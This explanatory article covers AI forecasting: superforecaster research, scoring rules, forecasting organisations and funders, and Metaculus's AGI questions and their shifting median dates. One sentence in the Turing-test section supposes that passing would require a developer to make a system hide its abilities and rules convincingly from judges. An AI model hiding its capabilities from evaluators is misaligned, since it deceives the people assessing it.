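# Forecasting AI progress: the superforecasters, platforms and tournaments, and their track record

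## How forecasting tournaments work and where superforecasters came from

AI forecasting means assigning numerical probabilities to future developments in artificial intelligence, such as when a system will pass a given test or whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and then checking those probabilities against events. Forecasters include academic researchers, amateurs with good records, small research institutes and, recently, AI systems. Some use public websites such as Metaculus, where anyone may enter a forecast. Others enter tournaments, in which many people answer the same questions and the organisers rank them by accuracy.

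Most of the methods used to forecast AI progress came from earlier research on political forecasting, especially the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The reputation of the "superforecasters", whom people now consult about AI, comes from a tournament about world politics that ended in 2015.

### Tetlock's experts

In the 1980s Tetlock noticed that respected Cold War analysts disagreed about how the conflict was going and where it would lead, as Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). Tetlock started to collect predictions that he could later mark right or wrong. Each expert spread ten points over three possible outcomes according to how likely each seemed, as Collins describes in *Expert Political judgment*. The outcomes might be economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The project ran for almost 20 years, and the Long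 Now Foundation (2007) counted 284 experts and 28,000 forecasts.

The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Tetlock did find differences among the experts, using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain events through one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many small ones. The best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variance in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs' less than 7%, according to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*. Hedgehogs even did worse inside their own specialism than outside it. But *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found no significant link between accuracy and whether 743 forecasters rated themselves as hedgehogs or foxes. A single self-rating is a crude measure, though,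 and many hedgehogs may have wrongly rated themselves as foxes.

### The IARPA tournament

In 2010, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, called for proposals to improve forecasting. *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010) cited research in other fields where mathematically combining many independent judgments had consistently improved forecasts. Five university teams entered the resulting tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. Each team recruited its own forecasters and chose how to combine their answers, and IARPA scored all five on the same questions.

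Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, from the University of Pennsylvania. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, it won clearly enough that IARPA stopped funding the other teams after the second year. Goldstein (2016) put the team's lead over benchmark methods at more than 50% in *HFC Proposers’ Day*, a briefing for IARPA's next forecasting programme.

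IARPA chose the questions, so the teams could not pick subjects that suited them. A usable question has to leave as little room as possible for argument about whether the event happened. One question concerned a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China in 2012, defined as at least 20 infected people and five casualties. It closed on 30 December, or earlier if the outbreak came first.

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, follow another question through its life. On 1 September 2011 forecasters had to say whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would cause at least one civilian death by 31 December. The best of them began at roughly 20%, which was the base rate: how often such events had occurred in past four-month periods. As quiet weeks went by they lowered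 the figure. Then, on 11 December, a Chinese fisherman whom the South Korean coast guard had caught fishing illegally stabbed one of its officers to death with a piece of broken glass. The question resolved yes, and nearly everyone had been on the wrong side of it. (Whether a coast guard officer counts as a civilian is the sort of point on which even a carefully worded question can turn.)

### Scoring a forecast

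The tournament ranked people by the Brier score, which came from weather forecasting. For a yes-or-no question its simplest form is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose two forecasters give an event 80% and 60%, and it happens. The first scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it had not happened, they would have scored 0.64 and 0.36. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 each time.

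IARPA used Brier's original version, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. On a yes-or-no question this doubles the result, so the scale runs from 0 to 2 and the two forecasters get 0.08 and 0.32. The Good Judgment Project's published scores are all on the doubled scale. On the China Sea question its trained teams averaged 1.44, about what a person would get by saying 15% throughout, while untrained people working alone averaged 1.31. The teams did worse because they had put more trust in the usual run of events, which is normally wise. Scores on single questions are therefore weak evidence of skill.

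The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but states p can expect, on the simple scale, a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and the right-hand side is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". Plausible rules can lack it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of paying forecasters the probability they put on the correct answer. Asked whether a fair die will show a six, a person who says 5% then earns 0.80 on average, and a person who gives the true figure of 17% earns only 0.72.

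Metaculus itself uses logarithms. A forecaster's log score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, and the peer score compares it with everybody else's:

peer score of forecaster i = 100 × the average, over all other forecasters j, of (ln pᵢ − ln pⱼ)

If the forecasters at 80% and 60% were the only two on the question, the first would get 100 × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.6) = +28.8 and the second −28.8. Peer scores on a question always sum to zero. Unlike raw Brier scores, they don't reward forecasters for picking easy questions, but the same forecast scores lower against stronger rivals. The log score also penalizes misplaced certainty more heavily than the Brier score does. Moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by 2.3 if wrong. Metaculus averages the score over the whole time a question is open,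 so a good forecast entered on the last day counts for very little.

### How the project found its superforecasters

The Good Judgment Project ran experiments inside the tournament. It recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. All had at least a bachelor's degree, 83% were men, and their average age was 36. The project randomly assigned them to receive training or none, and to work alone, alone but able to see the crowd's forecasts, in teams, or in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. The main training module took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for comparable past cases, to average several estimates when they had them, and to watch for overconfidence.

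After the first year, the project took the five best performers from each of its 12 experimental conditions, named these 60 people superforecasters and put them into five teams of 12. It describes them as the top 2%, but any group has a top 2%, and there is no break in the data at that point. *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?* discusses this objection. The project picked new superforecasters each year, and Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of it, has kept adding to the pool.

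What happened to the first 60 in the following year is the better evidence. Mellers and colleagues reported these average scores for questions that stayed open at least a month:

| Group in year 2 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
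| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week a question was open, the superforecasters were already about as accurate as people working alone were in its last week. As a group, they did not slip back towards the average after their first year, as would be expected if their success had been luck. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.4 for people working alone and 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

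It is impossible to tell from this design how much of this was talent, because all 60 went into elite teams, leaving no equally good group in ordinary conditions for comparison. Mellers, Tetlock and their co-workers acknowledge this in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, where they call superforecasters "partly discovered and partly created". About 70% of superforecasters kept the status from one year to the next, according to a review of the project that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote for the research group AI Impacts, and the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65 across all forecasters.

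That is still a lot of persistence for a field in which many people had suspected there was no skill. Mellers and colleagues tested for skill among the 743 people who had taken part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 predictions. Across 199 questions, their average score was 0.30, better than the 0.53 they would have got by spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of consistency across questions, was 0.88 out of a possible 1. The researchers also identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after only 25 questions had closed, and the gap between the two groups lasted for the remaining two years.

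They then looked at what went with accuracy. Since lower Brier scores are better, a negative correlation means that people with more of something did better:

| Factor | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question (updating) | −0.49 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Time spent deliberating | −0.30 |
| Score on a pattern-reasoning test | −0.23 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | −0.18 and −0.20 |
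| Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 |

Of these factors, teams and training have the strongest evidence of being causes, because the project assigned them at random. Updating has the strongest link to accuracy, but that link is harder to interpret because people chose how often to return to a question, and those who returned had fresher news. When the researchers scored only each person's first forecast, the link with updating disappeared while the others remained strong. Frequent updating seems to show that someone is paying attention, which matters a lot over the life of a question.

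### Calibration and base rates

Forecasters are well calibrated if their probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. To measure calibration, researchers group forecasts by stated probability and compare each group with the share of its events that happened. The project's forecasters were well calibrated overall but tended towards overconfidence, which training reduced. They did worst when they claimed certainty. Forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time when made in the last fifth.

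Good calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful. If a fifth of the events on a list occur, a person who says 20% to every question is perfectly calibrated and has told nobody which events to expect. The Brier score captures both qualities, because it splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + variability

Discrimination is the degree to which a person gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. (The technical literature calls it "resolution", a word forecasters also use for settling a question.) Variability depends only on how often the events occur, so no forecaster can change it. The person who always says 20% has a calibration error of zero, discrimination of zero and a score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on the simple scale. Superforecasters beat the others on both calibration and discrimination, and Mellers and colleagues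 attribute much of that lead to discrimination.

A forecast should start with the base rate and then adjust for reasons to depart from it. Forecasters who had taken the training recorded which of its techniques they used for each prediction. AI Impacts reports that predictions for which they noted comparison classes, meaning sets of similar past cases, had an average score of 0.17 (lower is better), compared with 0.26 for the next-best technique. But forecasters may have used comparison classes on questions that had obvious ones and were easier to begin with. The method also requires that similar cases exist and that someone has counted them.

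### Why crowds beat most of their members

If two forecasters give an event probabilities of 80% and 60% and it happens, their scores on the simple scale average 0.10, while their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The difference of 0.01 is the variance of their forecasts. In general, the squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. The average forecast therefore never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average, and its advantage grows as they disagree more.

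Metaculus's Community Prediction is a median of forecasts, weighted towards recent ones, so one person who enters 99% on a whim hardly moves it. On any single yes-or-no question, about half the forecasters will beat the median, because about half are on the side of it nearer the outcome. Over a hundred questions, very few people are consistently on the right side, so the median scores better than most forecasters. Metaculus says the median also does better because it is less noisy and less biased than most individuals and updates more often. The median doesn't correct for errors that everyone makes in the same direction, as happened on the China Sea question.

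To combine its forecasts, the Good Judgment Project gave more weight to recent ones and to people who had better records or put in more effort, then pushed the combined figure towards 0 or 1, as Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues explain in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019). For example, forecasts of 80% and 60% are odds of 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, and their geometric mean is about 2.45 to 1, or 71%. Raising those odds to a power greater than one makes the forecast more extreme. An illustrative power of two turns 71% into 86%. The argument for this step is that each person holds different evidence, so the group knows more than its average opinion suggests. The full procedure beat a plain average of a control group's forecasts by as much as 60%.

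How much the last step contributed is disputed. One expert told Kokotajlo that later data made its success look like a fluke, and in the second year a single superforecaster beat the algorithm. Atanasov (2023) cites work suggesting that the skill of the forecasters in a crowd may matter more than the method of combining their forecasts.

The project's most famous result is that its forecasts beat those of a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies by 25 to 30%, according to AI Impacts. The market's traders were professional analysts with access to classified information. This result compares two crowds whose opinions the organisers combined in different ways, so it does not show that a typical superforecaster beats a typical analyst by that margin, although people often describe it that way.

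### How far ahead the questions looked

The tournament asked short-term questions about elections, wars, treaties, disease outbreaks and markets. In the first two years, questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and the longest for 418. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* reports that, over the whole programme, questions were usually resolved within 12 months. The research needed short-term questions because nobody can rank forecasters, or teach them through feedback, until the answers are known. The questions were also clearly defined, and *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) objects that real decisions seldom are.

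Kokotajlo accepted that the results might not carry over to technological change or to more distant events. But he noted that the recommended habits are not specific to politics, and that people who were accurate on one type of question tended to be accurate on others. Those types were all geopolitical or economic, however. In Tetlock's original study, the experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out, and Tetlock has written that there is no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters can predict anything ten years ahead beyond the "excruciatingly obvious".

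## The organisations, people and funders

The US government paid for the tournament that produced the first superforecasters. Philanthropists have since paid for much of the work applying its methods to AI, and commercial clients have paid for some of the rest. Most of the organisations that do this work are small, and the same people are involved in several of them.

### Platforms and research groups

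Good Judgment Inc, a private company that Tetlock co-founded, continues the Good Judgment Project as a business. According to its *Forecasting Services*, it sells subscriptions to forecasts on questions of broad interest, custom forecasts for individual clients, and training. The forecasters work in teams, and in *Who are the Superforecasters?* the company presents their probabilities to clients as a replacement for vague guesses. It also runs Good Judgment Open, a free public site where it looks for recruits.

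The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright founded Metaculus in November 2015. Aguirre had helped found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, the year before. Metaculus (2022) announced that it had become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to public aims. Its aims are to help the forecasting community grow, to inform decision-makers who serve the public, and to give the public access to forecasts. Deger Turan has been chief executive since 2024.

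Metaculus does not charge its forecasters. It raises money through grants and by inviting organisations to sponsor tournaments, set up private versions of the site or hire its Pro Forecasters. Metaculus says, for example, that the Pros sent monthly reports to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, during a season of respiratory disease. It also offers $175,000 a year in prizes for AI bots (Metaculus, 2026). Its product director recently demonstrated to Hanania an AI tool called Autocast, which forecasts almost any question a user types in (*A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*).

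The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is a nonprofit that runs studies and has no general public platform. Its chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, founded it with Tetlock and others, and it began work around the start of 2023. Mellers is a scientific adviser. Rosenberg described FRI's purpose in a reply to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), a post by a trader who had once ranked first on the prediction market Manifold. FRI pays experts whom policymakers trust, but who would never join a forecasting website, to answer the same questions as forecasters with good records. It also asks conditional questions, such as how much a given safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Rosenberg said in the same discussion that most of FRI's funding has gone to AI projects.

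The RAND Forecasting Initiative was the main attempt to build a public crowd of forecasters for US policymakers. It began as Foretell, a project that Michael Page led at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER, a programme at the University of Maryland's intelligence and security laboratory (CSET, *Forecasting U.S.-China Decoupling in the Semiconductor Industry*). INFER moved to the research organisation RAND two years later, where it hoped to become the world's leading crowd forecasting operation on policy questions (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024). RAND has since shut the platform down and left a read-only archive. By the initiative's own count, 3,433 forecasters made 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions over seven seasons, and 298 of those questions were scored.

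Some smaller groups forecast mainly for clients. The Swift Centre, in Britain, earns most of its money from organisations that want forecasts for a particular decision. One of its staff wrote in reply to *Forecasting is Way Overrated* that the centre had worked with leading AI companies and was advising a British minister's team. Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records, publishes joint estimates and takes commissions. Its members include Nuño Sempere, Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland. Sempere also co-founded Sentinel, whose forecasters watch the news for early signs of a global catastrophe.

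### Markets and AI companies

Prediction markets also produce probabilities about AI, as a by-product of trading. Manifold, founded in 2021 by Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett, is the closest to the forecasting community. Its users trade mainly in play money and can create their own questions. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money and are far larger. Tarek Mansour and Luana Lopes Lara founded Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, and Shayne Coplan founded Polymarket, which was built on cryptocurrency. *Forecasting is Way Overrated* puts monthly trading on each of these two in the tens of billions of dollars, much of it on things like basketball and the price of bitcoin.

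All three list questions about AI, but markets work best on questions that will be answered soon and that many people want to bet on. Buying a contract on an event ten years away ties up a trader's money for a decade. Rosenberg adds that markets give poor incentives for forecasting unlikely events and discourage people from sharing their reasons. FRI's paid panels are meant to fill these gaps.

The newest organisations in the field are companies that build AI forecasters. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. FutureSearch, one of the new companies, let him try its system for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), and he had a probability and an explanation in five minutes.

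Dan Schwarz, formerly chief technology officer of Metaculus, co-founded FutureSearch. Toby Shevlane, who had worked on the risks of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, co-founded the British company Mantic, and Theo Summer and Veniamin Veselovsky founded Preseen. Cassi is a fourth forecasting company. Veselovsky told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers. Some of Mantic's customers use its forecasts in trading. Mantic also supplies a large American company with scenarios for how that company's industry might be regulated, and has worked for the British government.

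Some of these companies also bet on their own forecasts. FutureSearch's Kalshi account gained 6% on an initial $100,000 between June and September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in a personal Kalshi account in seven months, the sixth-best return in the platform's history. FutureSearch still employs a human superforecaster, Tom Liptay, though Schwarz says Liptay knows the machines are going to surpass him.

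### How people become paid forecasters, and what they earn

Forecasting is unusual among skilled jobs because applicants can qualify by doing it publicly and unpaid. Each autumn, Good Judgment reviews the forecasters on Good Judgment Open. Candidates should have forecast on at least 100 questions, according to the rules quoted in *Will I (@Bayesian) be a superforecaster before 2027?*. The company looks most closely at their average accuracy, but also considers the quality of their comments and whether they are pleasant to work with. Those it selects go through a three-month probation.

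Metaculus chose its first Pro Forecasters in a similar way. They needed scores in the top 2% of users, at least a year's experience and a history of explaining their forecasts, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*. Metaculus had about two dozen Pro Forecasters at the time. Schoenegger had made about 6,000 forecasts in a year and a half while finishing a doctorate, but he said nobody yet knew whether 18 months of good results meant he would beat the average forecaster over the next 40 years.

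The RAND programme and its predecessors had larger paid groups, with 50 people in 2021 and up to 100 in 2023. These people were also called Pro Forecasters, but they were not Metaculus's Pros. Most had done well on the programme's own site. A few places went to outsiders, whom the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked for a top-50 ranking on a site such as Metaculus or Good Judgment Open (*Apply to be an RFI Pro Forecaster*).

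Pay varies enormously, as three advertisements show:

| Work | Pay | Time |
|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2025 season | $200 a month | 8–10 hours a month |
| AI research group hiring through Weekday AI, 2025 | $140–245 an hour | 10–20 hours a week |
| AI company hiring through Mercor | $200–400 an hour | 20–30 hours a week |

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Pro Forecaster Program* pays the equivalent of $20 to $25 an hour. Mercor's *Internal Human Super-Forecasters* would pay $4,000 for a single week at its lowest rate and shortest hours, as much as the RAND programme paid a forecaster in 20 months. The Mercor job and Weekday AI's *Superforecaster (AI Research Project)* (2025), which also pays more than RAND's, both involve helping to train or test AI systems that forecast. The Weekday AI job is contract work only. Tournament prizes are too small to replace wages. The humans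 in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup shared $5,000, and the leading entrants in Astral Codex Ten's 2025 contest, which had 2,975 participants, got about $100 each.

The organisations hire some of the same people because each treats success on the others' sites as a qualification. In *About*, Robert de Neufville lists work as a superforecaster for Good Judgment, a Pro Forecaster for Metaculus and a forecaster for the Swift Centre, as well as jobs for Microsoft AI and Preseen. He qualified as a superforecaster in IARPA's tournament in 2014. It is unclear how common such careers are, since the organisations do not publish a combined list. But when Metaculus's Pros and Good Judgment's superforecasters agree, they may not be doing so independently.

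### Effective altruists, rationalists and AI safety

Many people who moved from general forecasting to AI came through two overlapping communities. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and many have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the best ways. Rationalists, who gathered around blogs such as LessWrong, try to reason better under uncertainty and took up AI risk early. Forecasting suits both groups because forecasters have to state their beliefs as numbers and can see when they were wrong.

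Peter Wildeford co-founded Rethink Priorities, a research group in the effective altruism movement, and then the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank on the risks of advanced AI. He is also a Metaculus Pro and won the 2025 Astral Codex Ten contest, which Metaculus hosts. In *Open Thread 419* (2026), Alexander congratulated him and said he often relied on Wildeford's blog for his own opinions on geopolitics. Another Pro whom Metaculus profiles used to be a research fellow at Coefficient Giving, the foundation that has funded much of the field.

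Lennart Heim started as a volunteer on Foretell, where he met other forecasters every two weeks to work on questions together. He later researched AI governance at RAND, specialising in the computing power that advanced AI needs. In RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, he says his forecasting work had shown him signs of how important computing power would become before those signs appeared in Nvidia's share price.

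Turan moved in the opposite direction, from the AI Objectives Institute to Metaculus. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, lists him as a mentor. The Swift Centre staff member who replied to *Forecasting is Way Overrated* had been head of policy at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI. Some of the Centre's forecasters worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that Lifland of Samotsvety co-wrote.

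Ozzie Gooen founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) in 2019 to build software for estimating uncertain quantities, mainly for effective altruist researchers. Sempere worked there for a few years. In 2026 Gooen put QURI into maintenance mode and joined Google DeepMind to work on AI safety. He explains in Gooen (2026), *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, that a small organisation could not afford enough computing power and that he had become more concerned that advanced AI would arrive soon.

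### Where the money came from

The most important funder has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it has long-standing ties to effective altruism. By August 2022 it had given Metaculus $5.6 million. It also provided seed funding for INFER, supported FRI and QURI, and set up a Forecasting Fund. According to a commenter on *Forecasting is Way Overrated*, the fund gave out $15.9 million in 2025.

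Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* had a budget of $8–10 million for projects on AI forecasting and sound reasoning, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million. Applications closed in early February 2026. On 25 February the foundation added a notice that it was winding down the fund behind the request. It would still assess the applications but expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March.

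Coefficient Giving says that it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI. A separate call for courses, conferences and fellowships, which the University of Washington's CSDE (2026) circulated that March, also listed forecasting as a subject eligible for support. Forecasting projects may now have to compete with other ways of reducing AI risk, which one commenter thought would make the grants more useful. This competition probably favours work on AI over work on forecasting in general.

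Other funding sources have been unreliable too. Gooen recalls that the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, became interested in this kind of work before Coefficient Giving's fund did, and that both "closed fairly quickly". The Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported QURI, is also closing. Its replacement focuses on AI safety and governance but will also support forecasting, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026).

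Nobody in the dispute over this spending has produced a firm total. *Forecasting is Way Overrated* puts the effective altruist contribution at nearly $100 million, but its author had not yet added up every grant. He had also included millions for the Swift Centre, but accepted a correction after the centre said it never received the money. Another commenter guessed that forecasting received perhaps $10 million a year of the money available for AI and the long-term future, and only if the count included projects such as *AI 2027* and METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems.

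### Is it a closed circle?

The post's main complaint is that all this money has achieved little. Its author, who has himself made a five-figure sum on prediction markets, thinks effective altruists keep funding forecasting because it has become part of their culture, is fun and feels productive. He also warned Rosenberg that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should expect to overrate it. Another critic in the discussion accused the field of circular reasoning, with forecasters and their friends repeatedly assuring one another that forecasting is important.

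Rosenberg replied that FRI had influenced decisions at AI companies and in the US government, but that most of the details were confidential. FRI mainly shows its evidence to its funders and lets them judge it. That may be unavoidable, but it doesn't help much against a charge of circularity. His clearest public example has the same weakness because it involves FRI's own funder. An FRI study partly inspired Open Philanthropy to offer grants for better AI benchmarks. Citations in the International AI Safety Report and in newspapers are better evidence that outsiders pay attention to FRI, but they don't show that those outsiders decide anything differently.

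Forecasters who have the same funders, read the same blogs and discuss questions with the same people may make the same mistakes, which averaging their forecasts cannot remove. One of the many channels they share is the Effective Altruism Forum, where FRI's page lists 17 posts about its work from July 2023 to November 2025, and where Turan (2024) asked for ideas when Metaculus decided to make its software open source. This doesn't prove that anyone changed a probability to please a funder or a friend, and people can also reach similar views because they have seen the same good evidence.

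FRI's own results are the best answer to this concern. Rosenberg says he was surprised by how few of the experts FRI recruited from the AI industry, AI policy and other fields expected the kind of transformation that AI company leaders and the AI safety community talk about. A foundation worried about AI catastrophe therefore paid for studies in which many participants did not share its outlook. This is reassuring about FRI's panels, but less so about teams whose members come mostly from the AI safety community. FRI now plans to recruit more people who do expect a transformation, so that it can compare the two groups' accuracy as their predictions resolve.

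## Metaculus's questions on AI and its AGI dates

Writers who quote a "Metaculus date" for artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually mean the median answer to one of two questions that opened on the site in 2020. Nearly 2,000 people have answered each one. Each question defines AGI by four tests that a single AI system must pass, but the tests differ between the two. In mid-2026 the median was September 2027 for "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for general AI.

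### Weakly general AI

A user named Anthony posted the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* in January 2020. Its original title was *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. But the original text already described AGI as hard to define, and said the question's tests set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than a separate question about machines matching people in an adversarial test. Anthony wanted a definition tied to established benchmarks, with tests that a typical college-educated person would find easy.

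In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said that models had met three of the four, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026):

| What the system must do | Mollick's view |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation, at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize | Met by GPT-4.5 |
| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | Met by GPT-3 |
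| Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Met by GPT-4 |
| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Not met |

These results came from three different models, while the question requires one "unified" system that could, for instance, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name objects while playing the game. That is probably a small obstacle, since newer models are generally stronger. But the SAT test also requires that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Data drawn from much of the internet probably includes more than that, and developers seldom disclose their training data.

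*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test would be the hardest of the four, because it is the only one with an opponent trying to make the system fail. If Mollick is right, AI passed it before passing the video game test. That game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, is difficult for AI because a player must do many things correctly before earning any points.

Recent results on a similar task suggest that the game may now be within reach. ARC-AGI-3 puts AI systems into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so they have to work out the goal themselves. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. On 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median person.

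But for the question to resolve, somebody has to demonstrate a system that passes all four tests, or its developers have to state credibly that it can. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote. AI companies have little commercial reason to spend time on a 1980s video game. Broader announcements don't count. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither named a definition or a test.

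### General AI

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) followed in August of the same year with harder tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question for traders on that site, has an earlier wording of them. The system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges have instructions to expose the machine;
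- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions and with suitable robotic hardware;
- average 90% on a large set of exam-style questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% in every subject;
- solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

Current models can probably handle the exam questions and the programming. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. But the exam and programming benchmarks are old, and someone still has to run them and publish the results. A 2022 Metaculus question about the best score models will reach on the easier part of APPS closed to forecasts in September 2025, and Metaculus lists it as waiting to be resolved.

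Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test* (2022) had a median forecast of May 2029 after 175 people had answered. A judge in a Turing test can expose an ordinary chatbot by asking for something it refuses to provide, or by asking a question no human could answer so quickly. To build a system that passes, a developer would have to make it hide its abilities and rules convincingly, which is not the same as making it more capable.

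The model car is probably the main reason the general AI date is so much later than the weakly general one. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a career-advice organisation, notes that robotics lags behind other areas of AI. Building a detailed kit also requires many small steps in the right order, and one badly fitted part can spoil the rest. Robots are improving, though. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, can control a whole humanoid robot and has better use of its fingers, according to *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*.

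80,000 Hours considers this definition both too strict and too loose. An AI that could do most office work would not qualify if it could not control a robot. But a system could pass all four tests without being able to carry out a project lasting weeks or come up with an original scientific idea, so it might not be able to replace most remote workers. The advantage of using benchmarks is that outsiders can check the scores, while they could argue for years about whether a machine "really" has general intelligence. Using them was sensible in 2020, but it has tied the best-known forecasts of AGI to the benchmarks of that time.

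### How the dates have moved

The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported in 2023 that the median forecast for weakly general AI had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), a repost by the Lifeboat Foundation that July, adds that the new date was about 25 years earlier than the forecast in early 2020. For general AI, *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) recorded a median of 2032 in May 2024, and Longterm Wiki has a copy of the question from March 2026. These sources and Metaculus's own pages give the following history, in which the dates of the two 2025 entries are approximate.

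| When | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | | Lifeboat Foundation |
| 2020 | | about 2070 | 80,000 Hours |
| Mid-2022 | October 2042 | | The Decoder |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | | The Decoder |
| May 2024 | | 2032 | *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* |
| Early 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| Autumn 2025 | November 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
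| February 2026 | | 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

The weakly general median fell by 16 years between mid-2022 and mid-2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Other forecasts became shorter too, so the change was not limited to Metaculus's users or to the Atari test. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that can do every task better or more cheaply than people moved 13 years closer, to 2047, in the one year between rounds, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that on another Metaculus question, the probability that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects, rose from 26% in May 2020 to 80% in October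 2024.

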